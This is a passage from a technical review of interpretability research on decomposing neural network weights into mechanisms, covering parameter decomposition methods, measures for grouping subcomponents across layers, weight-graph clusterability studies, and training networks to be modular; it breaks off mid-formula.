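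The argument for a single output block is that its parts are always important together. The correct answer for this toy model therefore depends partly on the assumption that coactivation identifies mechanisms.

### Learning whole components directly

APD needs no separate grouping step, because its components already span all the layers. It starts with a set of random components and trains them to meet three conditions:

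- The components must add up to the network's own weights.
- Only a few components should be needed on any input. The method runs the network with only the k components that have the highest attributions, and trains them to reproduce the original output.
- Each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank, with the ranks added up over all layers. Rank changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so in practice APD penalises the matrices' singular values.

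On the two-layer toy model, Braun and colleagues started with 200 components, allowing for about half of them to fall out of use during training. The method learned components that each computed one of the functions, using neurons in both MLPs. This shows directly that an algorithm can find mechanisms that cross layers without first splitting the network into single-matrix pieces. The results were less clean than in the one-layer toy model, with more components covering two functions and some functions relying on several components.

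Braun and colleagues also ran an ablation test on the one-layer toy model, removing half of the components at a time. When they spared the components responsible for the active inputs, the output changed only slightly in most cases. When they removed those components too, the error rose sharply. Some runs that spared them still produced large errors, because some components also helped compute a second function.

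The main drawback is that so many full-size components take up a lot of memory. In the worst case, memory use grows with the square of the network's size, though Braun and colleagues expected more efficient versions to scale better.

APD also needs a value for k, the number of active components. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values that produced the known mechanisms, which is only possible when the mechanisms are known. Even then, APD performed poorly on the three-layer toy model, according to the SPD paper. APD is also slightly biased against mechanisms that span layers, which it was supposed to find. Its simplicity penalty adds up ranks layer by layer, so a computation can be penalized more when it is spread over two layers than when it sits in one.

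### Clustering by causal importance

SPD needs less compute and is more stable, but it leaves the subcomponents ungrouped. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes a way to group them automatically. The method records every subcomponent's causal importance over many inputs and computes the Pearson correlation between each pair, whichever layers they come from. These correlations become the edge weights of a graph, which spectral clustering divides into groups.

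The Pearson correlation of two sets of scores is

r = cov(g₁, g₂) / (σ₁σ₂)

where cov is their covariance and each σ is a standard deviation. It is 1 when the scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Suppose that in an idealised version of the two-layer toy, each input is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The two subcomponents for input 42 score 1 on the same 5 per cent of examples, so their correlation is 1. A subcomponent for input 42 and one for input 43 coincide on 0.25 per cent of examples, exactly as chance predicts, so their correlation is 0. The graph falls apart into pairs, and almost any clustering algorithm would find them.

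The output block is harder for this measure because a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on every input has a standard deviation of 0, which makes its correlation with anything undefined. If the scores vary slightly around 1, the correlation measures only those small fluctuations. Counting how often two subcomponents are important together avoids this problem, but it would also join any two computations that are always active.

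The workshop paper reports that the method recovered the correct structure in synthetic models with known circuits. In small language models, it found clusters spanning several layers, and their top-activating texts suggested functions such as tracking important entities or handling verb tense. The paper offers these clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests. That seems right, because the method selects subcomponents that are important on the same inputs, so we would expect the texts they respond to to have something in common.

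### Ten similarity measures on the same toys

Correlation between importance scores is one way to measure whether two subcomponents belong together. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten measures on 20 trained decompositions of the residual MLP toy models. Fifteen came from SPD, five each for the one-, two- and three-layer versions, and five came from VPD for the two-layer version. Mayner used the weights to determine the correct groups, placing subcomponents from different layers' input matrices together if they served the same input.

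Mayner preregistered the comparison's predictions and decision rule. The main prediction was that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation. Fisher cosine compares the directions in which small changes to two subcomponents move the output, regardless of when the network uses them. This is a reasonable idea, since one might expect parts of the same mechanism to affect the output in similar ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Pair AUC | Mean ARI |
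|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous coactivation | Causal importances across inputs, at their full values | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Binary coactivation, threshold 0.1 | Whether both importances exceed 0.1 on the same inputs | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Binary coactivation, threshold 0.01 | Whether both importances exceed 0.01 on the same inputs | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Full K-FAC | What the subcomponents read, and how what they write affects the output | 0.942 | 0.248 |
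| Tangent-field | The small changes in output that each subcomponent would cause across inputs | 0.870 | 0.211 |
| Conditional Fisher | A conditional version of Fisher cosine | 0.658 | 0.096 |
| Shuffled | Scrambled data, as a control | 0.501 | −0.001 |
| Fisher cosine | The directions in which small changes to each subcomponent move the output | 0.422 | −0.012 |
| Hellinger | Effects on the output, using a standard distance between probability distributions | 0.711 | −0.014 |
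| Identity-G | A control that leaves out the direction of the effects | 0.449 | −0.021 |

The prediction failed. Fisher cosine did no better than shuffled data, while continuous coactivation recovered the groups almost perfectly. The difference in mean ARI was 1.004 (95% confidence interval 0.985 to 1.016). Continuous coactivation averaged at least 0.97 on every type of toy network, so the result is not explained by a single group of easy cases.

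Lowering the threshold for binary coactivation from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the mean ARI from 0.976 to 0.761. At 0.01, a subcomponent counts as used even if its importance is only 2 per cent, so weak and accidental overlaps count as much as real ones. The drop was probably uneven, because the confidence interval for the loss relative to continuous coactivation runs from 0 to 0.68.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) gave the most puzzling result. In its usual form, it scores two subcomponents u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ by

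(v₁ᵀAv₂)(u₁ᵀGu₂)

where A describes how the activations entering the two matrices vary together, and G does the same for the gradients at their outputs. The score is large if the subcomponents read related things and what they write matters to the output in related ways. This sounds close to what belonging to one mechanism should mean, and K-FAC does separate pairs well. Its AUC of 0.942 means that a randomly chosen correct pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong pair about 94 per cent of the time. Yet its clusters had a mean ARI of only 0.248.

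This is probably because wrong pairs vastly outnumber correct ones. The two input matrices of the two-layer toy have 200 subcomponents between them, each with one correct partner and 198 wrong ones. If 5.8 per cent of wrong pairs outrank a typical correct pair, and the errors are spread evenly, about 11 or 12 wrong candidates will outrank the correct partner. Each time a clustering algorithm chooses a wrong candidate, it can pull further subcomponents into the wrong group. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a measure will produce good clusters when the groups are small and numerous, as mechanisms in a language model might be.

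The average also combines very different results for the two decomposition methods. K-FAC scored 0.800 on the five VPD decompositions, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on the 15 from SPD. The VPD cases were narrower because Mayner excluded all ten of their output matrices after they failed a quality check. The remaining task was mostly to match subcomponents between two input matrices.

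For all the ARI figures in the table, Mayner gave the clustering algorithm the true number of groups, which nobody knows for a real network. When Mayner also tried a range of other numbers, the average lead of continuous coactivation over shuffled data fell from 0.99 to 0.47. Shuffled data should score close to 0 whatever the number of groups, so coactivation's own ARI must have averaged roughly 0.47. The range presumably included some poor guesses, and a good method for choosing the number could do better than this average. The near-perfect score shows only how well coactivation separates the groups when their number is known.

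### When the parts of different mechanisms are active together

These toy networks are unusually well suited to clustering by coactivation because each mechanism has its own triggering input, and these inputs switch on largely independently. An input-matrix subcomponent has a high importance score when its trigger is present, so scores are nearly identical within a mechanism and nearly unrelated between mechanisms.

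Coactivation is also close to the definition of a mechanism in this line of work. The VPD paper suggests that parameters repeatedly used together across different inputs may be part of the same mechanism. Mayner's test still wasn't circular, because the correct groups came from the weights rather than the importance scores. It confirmed that the learned scores follow the functions built into the weights. But it could show little about what happens when two mechanisms are regularly active together, because the toy networks contain few such cases.

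Filan raised this problem with Sharkey using the example of a moving car, which always has a steering angle and a speedometer reading. APD looks for components that are few and simple. Describing the steering wheel and speedometer as one component is no more complicated than describing them separately, and it leaves one component active instead of two, so Filan suspected that APD would merge them. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car is being explained, but agreed that the data must include situations in which one is active without the other. For a language model, the grouping therefore depends on the text used to compute it.

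Mayner's second benchmark consisted of 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, so the correct answer was again known. Binary and continuous coactivation both failed, with an ARI of about 0, while Fisher cosine reached 0.361 and K-FAC 0.314. This is almost the reverse of the result on the residual MLPs.

Mayner doesn't count this as a victory for Fisher cosine because the preregistered rule counted a comparison only if the baseline had a pair AUC of at least 0.60, and binary coactivation's was 0.474. The rule is sensible for comparing measures, since beating a broken baseline proves little. But it can't protect someone grouping the parts of a language model, because calculating the AUC requires knowing which pairs are correct. That person would get coactivation clusters with no warning that the scores behind them were uninformative.

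A further test used a grid of constructed cases that separately varied the correlation between the mechanisms' triggers and the angle between their effects on the output. At an angle of zero, different mechanisms have the same effect, so Fisher cosine has little to distinguish them by. At that angle, binary coactivation led by 0.484 in ARI when the triggers were independent. Its lead fell to 0.221 when the triggers had a correlation of 0.5, because the mechanisms were active together more often.

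Over the whole grid, Fisher cosine led by 0.161 on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.026 to 0.336, so the comparison was inconclusive. Since Fisher cosine lost where the effects were identical, it must have won clearly in some of the other cases, presumably where the triggers overlapped and the effects differed. Ordinary text probably contains many such cases, like the bracket and Greek-letter parts on a page of mathematics. Mayner later found that coactivation also did best on a language model with 67 million parameters, though no correct grouping exists for that model.

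Computations that are always active are the extreme case for clustering by coactivation. The SPD paper includes a toy model that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix, and expands them again. SPD correctly found five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the identity matrix, where APD had failed. The network uses both identity subcomponents on almost every input, so coactivation would correctly group them together. But if the network had a second step that was always active, coactivation would put that step in the same group, even if it did something completely different.

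Sharkey accepts a similar consequence for APD, which would return a whole network as one component if the network used all its mechanisms on every input. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) may do this, but Sharkey considers them unusual and expects language models to be easier to divide. A researcher who wanted to understand the steps inside that one component would still need another way to separate them.

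### An induction head with two steps

The residual MLP has no token positions, so it can't be used to test whether a method can group parts that act at different points in a text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, studied a toy model that can. They trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs on sequences of 64 tokens. A special token S appears once at a random position and again at the end. The network has to predict M, the token that followed the first S, which can be any ordinary token.

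Solving this takes two steps. In the first layer, the position of M attends to the token before it and records that M follows an S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the position with that record and copies the identity of M. This pattern is called an induction head, and researchers have found versions of it in real language models.

Christensen and Smith decomposed the network with a version of SPD in which a subcomponent's causal importance can depend on the other tokens in the sequence. Only 16 subcomponents remained in use. The first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices had one each. The second layer's value matrix had 11, of which about five were active on a typical sequence. They suggest that this matrix needs more because it has to carry enough information to tell M apart from every other token.

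The subcomponents were active almost exactly where the two-step explanation predicts:

| Position | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First S | Key, value | None |
| M | Query | Key, value |
| Final S | None | Query |

Christensen and Smith identified the circuit by examining these scores directly, without a clustering algorithm. An algorithm that grouped parts by coactivation at the same token would produce the rows of this table. It would put the first layer's query with the second layer's key and value, which belong to a different step, and leave the second layer's query by itself. If each matrix counts as one part and each step as a correct group, the ARI would be 0.12. If the whole induction head counts as one mechanism, the ARI would be exactly 0. The VPD clustering algorithm would have the same problem.

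Counting coactivation over whole sequences would fix part of this. Every training sequence needs both steps, so the five single subcomponents would always be active together and end up in one group. But the count could no longer separate the first step from the second. The 11 value subcomponents would also be less closely tied to the rest, since fewer than half of them are active on an average sequence. To recover the order of the steps, an algorithm would need attributions showing that the second layer's key reads what the first layer wrote at M.

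There is good evidence that the first step works as described. When Christensen and Smith removed the position information from M before applying the query matrix, M's attention to the first S fell from 1.0 to 0.094. The decomposed network also reproduced the original's predictions almost exactly. However, its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, because most positions in the first layer have no effect on the final prediction, but it does show that the mechanism is only partly known. The task guarantees that information must move in two steps, but it doesn't determine which parts of the weights carry it, and Christensen and Smith say that a correct answer is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

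## Whether the weights of trained networks form clusters

Before parameter decomposition existed, researchers tried to find mechanisms in ordinary trained networks more directly, by clustering the graph of connection weights. A cluster in this graph can span any number of layers. If this approach worked well, there would be much less need for learned scores of what each part does.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough version of this work and replaced *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. It uses spectral clustering to split each network into 12 clusters, up from four in the earlier paper. Both papers compare each network's normalised cut with those of shuffled copies, and the later one uses 50 copies per network.

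### More clusterable than a shuffle, but not separate

Their main test networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After training, they pruned each network by gradually deleting 90 per cent of its weights. All five pruned digit networks had a lower normalised cut than every one of their shuffled copies. Their average was 8.88, compared with 9.18 for the shuffled copies, a difference of almost ten times the shuffled copies' standard deviation.

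The gap looks much smaller if the normalised cut is divided by the number of clusters, which gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster. That share was 74 per cent in the trained networks and 77 per cent in the shuffled ones. The clusters are very unlikely to be an accident, but about three quarters of a typical cluster's connection weight goes to neurons outside it, so nobody could expect to understand what it computes by studying it on its own. The 2020 paper already described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

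The same conversion can be used to compare architectures. For the convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter) rather than a single neuron.

| Network | Training | Weight leaving clusters | Same, after shuffling | Networks below every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | Plain | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits | Pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
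| MLP, digits | Dropout, pruned | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits | L1 penalty, pruned | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruned | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | L2 penalty | 67% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photos | Dropout | 74% | 69% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photos | Dropout, pruned | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photos | Pretrained | 65% | 68% | 1 of 1 |
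| Inception-V3, ImageNet photos | Pretrained | 24% | 24% | 0 of 1 |

The result doesn't hold for every architecture. Small convolutional networks were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffles, and pruning didn't help. VGG, a deeper convolutional design, was more clusterable than its shuffles only when Filan and colleagues combined dropout with pruning, and practitioners don't usually prune. But the six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

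The absolute figure can be misleading on its own. Only 24 per cent of Inception-V3's weight leaves the clusters, but this is mostly due to the network's architecture. Its designers built it out of parallel branches, which stay in place when the weights are shuffled. The trained and shuffled networks differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Pruning, dropout and regularisation

Pruning lowers the cut of an MLP partly because any sparse graph is easier to divide, so it lowers the cuts of the shuffled networks too. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, which left the pattern of surviving connections intact. The trained networks still had lower cuts than these shuffled ones, so the strengths of the surviving connections matter as well.

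Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, widened the gap between trained and shuffled MLPs from about 3 percentage points to 7. It might be expected to blur any clusters, because a neuron can't rely on a few others that may be switched off. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, only one of ten MLPs trained without dropout was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clustered than all their shuffled versions.

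Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small digit classifiers and grouped the neurons in each layer by how similarly they behaved, maximising the modularity score Q. They too had predicted that dropout would lower Q, but it raised Q more than any other form of regularisation they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within a cluster became near copies of one another, presumably so that the network could still work when dropout switched some of them off. Lange and colleagues think this may also explain Filan's result, in which case the clusters that dropout produces are largely groups of redundant neurons rather than mechanisms.

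Regularisation by penalising large weights had erratic effects. An L1 penalty (on the weights' absolute size) combined with pruning left digit MLPs far less clusterable than their shuffles, with 84 per cent of the weight leaving the clusters instead of 23. The shuffled figure is probably the odd one, because if a few strong connections hold most of the weight, shuffling can scatter them into small disconnected pieces that can be separated without cutting any connections. With an L2 penalty (on the squared size), some networks had cuts close to zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until this no longer happened, which is defensible but means their L2 averages omit some of the networks that L2 training produces.

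### What the clusters follow from

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters appear because different regions of a network compute different things. They tested this with images containing two digits side by side. In one version the digits differ and the network must give the last digit of their sum, so it helps to process each half separately. In the other version both halves show the same digit. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 6 percentage points for the addition task and only 1 point for the other. This is the paper's best evidence that weight clusters reflect a division of labour, but with images of clothing the gaps were 3.4 and 2.9 points.

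A second test gave evidence against the hypothesis. Its dataset mixed digit images with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled separate kinds of image, the mixture should have given lower cuts than either dataset alone, but the cuts fell between those of the two datasets.

The result hardest to reconcile with a division of labour came from networks trained on random noise. Filan and colleagues used 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which a network can only memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised them and were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, by about 3 percentage points. The margin was slightly larger than for the real digits, although these networks also trained for longer. Networks trained on 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Clusters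 therefore seem to come from learning rather than from the training procedure itself. But random labels have no subtasks to divide up, so clusters of this strength can't be good evidence that a network contains meaningful mechanisms.

### Whether the clusters are specialised

A weak cluster could still have a recognisable function, and Hod and colleagues designed tests for one. They clustered whole networks, then split each cluster by layer into subclusters. For each subcluster, they drew 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. This is a good control because removing ten neurons from a narrow late layer may do more damage than removing ten from a wide early one.

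They measured importance by removing a subcluster and recording how much test accuracy fell. They measured coherence, meaning how much the neurons in a group respond to the same thing, in several ways. One was to compare the drop in accuracy across image classes, since removing a group specialised in trucks should reduce accuracy on trucks more than on cats. Another was to generate an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite the whole group, the neurons probably detect related things.

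To combine the subclusters of a network, they ranked each one against its random groups and computed

F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the rank of subcluster i as a fraction, with low values for the most important or coherent. Chance gives about 0.98. This statistic mostly picks up whether a network has some outstanding subclusters. A separate effect measure describes the average subcluster, where 1 means no different from random groups and 1.05 means about 10 per cent higher. The results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network were:

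| Network | Importance, F | Importance, effect | Class differences, effect | Shared image, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Not tested |

Clustering by weights finds some highly important groups along with many that matter little. Every network had more highly important subclusters than expected by chance. But in three of the five, removing the average subcluster did less damage than removing random neurons, and in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 it did only about half as much.

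The subclusters were also no more specialised by class than random groups, and often less. This doesn't rule out specialisation, because a group that detects fur or wheels would affect several classes. The shared-image test is meant to detect that kind of group, but the measured effects are small. VGG-16's score of 1.04 means the generated images excited true subclusters about 9 per cent more strongly than random groups. On the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on correlated activations scored 1.33 and clusters based on weights scored 0.87. Hod and colleagues found neither weights nor activations clearly better overall, and recommend using both to screen for groups to study further.

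Hod and colleagues split clusters by layer, which made the controls fair, but they never removed a whole cross-layer cluster or checked whether its pieces in different layers worked together. This is the design's main gap for assembling mechanisms across layers.

### From image classifiers to language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a stricter and simpler measure. They divide the input and output neurons of a weight matrix into k clusters each, pair the clusters up, and compute

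C = (sum of squared weights inside paired clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If C is 1, the matrix consists of k blocks that don't interact at all. Equal clusters drawn at random give about 1/k.

In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two clusters gave a C of 0.6, where chance is 0.5, so about 40 per cent of the squared weight connected one cluster to the other. The clusters became more interconnected as the number of clusters, k, rose. Golechha and colleagues also tried grouping weights that tended to be updated together during training, which helped slightly. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

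This agrees with Filan's findings more than the two papers' titles suggest. Both groups found more structure than expected by chance, and neither found separate modules. But Golechha and colleagues scored one matrix at a time, so their measure could miss a mechanism spread thinly across many layers.

More recent work on language models mostly starts from function rather than the weights. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how many neurons each pair of 46 tasks shares. Tasks from the same cognitive domain shared more neurons, even after controls for how similar their prompts were in meaning. A model could show this pattern even if its weights did not form clusters, so this finding neither confirms nor refutes the weight-based results.

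### Training networks to be modular

Of the methods Filan and colleagues tried for training networks to form more separate modules, the one that needs the least extra computation changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag to compensate. They then trained the network as usual. In MLPs trained on digits, 48 per cent of the weight left the clusters after pruning, compared with 74 per cent under normal initialisation, with no loss of accuracy. In convolutional networks the method had very little effect.

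Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections, an idea inspired by the brain, where long connections use more resources. Without the penalty, related neurons need not end up near each other, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. On many simple tasks, the method produced modular networks whose structure, such as the composition of a mathematical formula, is visible in a diagram. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

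Golechha and colleagues added C to the training objective, usually with four clusters. They found that the choice of clusters made no lasting difference, so they assigned neighbouring neurons to equal blocks and let training adapt the network to them. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly, and all its weight matrices became fully clusterable. They also fine-tuned three families of language models, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, in the same way.

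The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues used an automatic pruning method to find the connections needed for each image class. These circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in the modular one. The modular network's penalty applied to only 1,024 of its 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections can't explain the difference, and training must have reorganised the rest of the network too.

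However, the modules didn't become more specialised. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network were also specialised by class. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised in any category of problem with or without the penalty, and the modular model performed worse. For about 80 per cent of the text examples, the modular GPT-2 failed whichever single module Golechha and colleagues left switched on in one layer.

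They suggest they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. Another possibility is that a language model has far more than four things to keep apart. Forcing its neurons into four blocks reduces interaction between blocks but does not specifically encourage the network to sort its computations by subject.

### A task with four independent functions

Modular structure can match function when the task has separate parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network to compute four outputs from four input numbers, with each output a different non-linear function of one input. The ideal network has four separate channels. Ordinary training doesn't find it, because a network can also solve the task by mixing the inputs early and undoing the mixing later.

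Qian and colleagues added random noise to each neuron's activity during training. The network stayed mixed when the noise was the same size for every neuron, but four separate modules appeared in the weights when the noise grew with the neuron's activity, as it does in the brain. They argue that a mixed network relies on unwanted terms cancelling exactly. Suppose the first output is f₁(x₁) plus some function of x₂ minus the same function of x₂. Without noise the extra terms cancel, but noise disturbs the two copies differently and leaves an error.

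They then replaced the noise with a fixed penalty that has much the same effect:

L = Σ w² h²

Here h is a neuron's activity, w is one of its outgoing weights, and the sum is over all connections in the network. A standard L2 penalty leaves out h² and produced no modules. Dropout did produce them, since switching off a neuron disturbs the network more when the neuron is more active. This is a second possible explanation for Filan's dropout result, and it is more encouraging than redundancy because the modules correspond to real functions. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes in an image classifier.

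The penalty also worked when two of the functions shared inputs. When the task required mixing the second and third inputs before applying the functions, the first layer formed three modules and later layers formed four. When the mixing came at the end, only the last layer mixed anything. An algorithm that assigned every neuron to one of four fixed channels through the whole network would have missed these differences between layers.

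The main obstacle is data, because the number of training examples needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. Qian and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for a learner that isn't given the task's structure in advance, because it has to learn which outputs don't depend on which inputs. Networks with activation functions that flatten out at high values were also less modular. A language model has far more than four functions, and they share most of their inputs, so this experiment is best read as showing that weight clusters can track mechanisms under favourable conditions.

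### When structure and function come apart

A clean split in the weights doesn't guarantee that the parts do different things. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman designed networks with densely connected modules joined by a limited number of connections, then measured whether each module specialised. In general, the modules specialised reliably only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. It also helped if the network had few resources to spare and its inputs were separable.

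Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber identified modules by function in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021). They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one chosen function. They found that common architectures often fail to reuse weights when the same operation is needed in a new context. For example, a network that adds two pairs of numbers may have a separate adder for each pair. A clustering algorithm that returned both adders would describe the structure correctly, but a researcher looking for "the addition mechanism" would have to notice that the two groups do the same thing.

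Lange and colleagues compared two families of similarity measure in their digit classifiers, one based on whether two neurons respond to the same changes in the input and the other on whether they have related effects on the output. Measures within a family usually produced similar clusters, but there was little agreement between the families. Untrained networks showed the same disagreement, and training only slightly reduced it. Anyone claiming that structural clusters should match functional ones therefore needs to specify what "functional" means. Lange and colleagues also point out that useful functions often have to share information, as when knowing what an object is helps to locate it, so strict separation may be the wrong goal.

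### Neurons as the wrong basis

All of these graphs use neurons or channels as nodes. This choice could hide real modules if the network represents features in superposition, because the same computation looks sparse or dense depending on the directions used to describe it.

In an invented example, a layer does two unrelated jobs. It multiplies a quantity p by 3 and passes a quantity q on unchanged. If one neuron carries p and another carries q, the weight matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph falls into two pieces with a normalised cut of 0. Now let one neuron in each layer carry (p + q)/√2 and the other (p − q)/√2. The weight matrix becomes

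[2 1]
[1 2]

and every neuron connects to both neurons in the next layer. The best split now has a normalised cut of 0.67, although the layer still does the same two jobs.

The problem is especially bad for a transformer's residual stream. Apart from some details of normalisation, one can rotate its coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weight matrices without changing any output. Each MLP matrix has the residual stream on one side, so a graph built from the matrix's entries depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This may be one reason Golechha and colleagues found so little structure in Pythia, though their result for the CIFAR-10 network needs another explanation.

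In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq and colleagues tried to find a better basis. Their method first drops directions in the activations that are irrelevant to the computation. It then aligns the remaining directions with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each activation in the next layer changes when an activation in this layer changes slightly. In the two-job example, the singular vectors are p and q, and the matrix again has 3 and 1 on its diagonal. Finally, the method scales each direction by its importance to later layers, which gives a graph of interactions that a researcher could try to cluster.

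On a small transformer trained on modular addition and on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new directions were more relevant to the computation and interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, the standard way of finding the main directions of variation. On language models, the method did not substantially improve interpretability or sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that it was not applicable to large language models in its current form.

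One likely reason is that a basis for n dimensions contains at most n directions. Any method that only rotates neurons would fail on the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, because 50 directions are too few for each function to have its own. Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq worked on next, doesn't have this limit.

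## Grouping the parts of weight matrices in a language model

The interpretability company Goodfire published VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) in May 2026. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to split a four-layer language model into about 10,000 live subcomponents, then wrote an algorithm that groups these into components, which can span several matrices and layers. The grouping means little unless the decomposition into subcomponents is sound.

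### How VPD chooses the parts

VPD keeps the random ablation masks of its predecessor, SPD, and adds an adversary. During training, the adversary adjusts the masks to push the masked network's output as far as possible from the original network's output. Training then updates the subcomponents and their causal importance scores to reduce this difference.

VPD also discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated computations. The sum of two rank-one pieces is sometimes also rank-one, so a single subcomponent can serve two computations that rarely happen at once. A simple penalty on causal importance doesn't prevent this, because splitting the subcomponent wouldn't reduce the total importance. VPD therefore adds a penalty of roughly n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is fully important at n token positions. For one that is important at 500 positions, the penalty is about 4,480. Splitting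 it into two that are each important at 250 of those positions lowers the total penalty to about 3,990. Some mixed subcomponents remain, such as one in the first layer that is active on female names and in scientific text.

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, and about a quarter of them were still live at the end. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained versions that started with between half and four times as many. All of these ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents, by a slightly different definition of "live", so the final number seems to depend more on the network than on the starting number.

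The subcomponents account for much, but not all, of the model's behaviour. With every subcomponent switched on, the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did 82 per cent of the way through its training. With only the causally important ones switched on at each position, it predicts text as well as the original did about 12 per cent of the way through.

### Why explanations have to survive an adversary

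A decomposition can reproduce every output of a model and still not explain how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that creates a separate component for each training input, builds it to give the right output on that input, and assigns it an importance of 0 on all others. Keeping only the important component for each input would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but the components would form a lookup table that could be built without looking inside the network.

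VPD rules this out by requiring that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination. In the lookup table, leaving a few supposedly unimportant parts switched on would ruin the output.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose a set of parts S₁ explains the model's behaviour on one input and S₂ explains it on another. The two sets form a joint explanation only if the network works on both inputs with all the parts in S₁ and S₂ switched on. On the first input, any extra parts from S₂ have an importance of 0, so leaving them on should make no difference. If it does, the two explanations contradict each other, and adding more inputs will make this worse.

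Grouping also depends on accurate importance scores, because the algorithm uses only these scores to count how often subcomponents are important together over many inputs. If a subcomponent scores 0 at positions where it affects the output, the counts will be wrong and so will the groups.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured robustness by letting a new adversary search for the most damaging masks. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The decomposition is therefore somewhat robust to a weak adversary but not to a strong one.

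Complete robustness would be the wrong target, however, because in a network that uses superposition, circuits that aren't needed on an input still add small errors, which normally cancel out. An adversary could change the output by removing only the negative errors, without exposing a flaw in the decomposition. The evaluation makes this harder by requiring the adversary to use the same masks for every input in a batch of 128 sequences. The figures above include this restriction, so the collapse at 160 steps is hard to dismiss as noise on individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined into a global one.

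### Grouping by description length

The grouping algorithm looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which parts the model uses. It counts a group as important at a token position if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01 there. If sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, the cost of a grouping with k groups is

L = Σ sᵢ (log₂k + α rᵢ)

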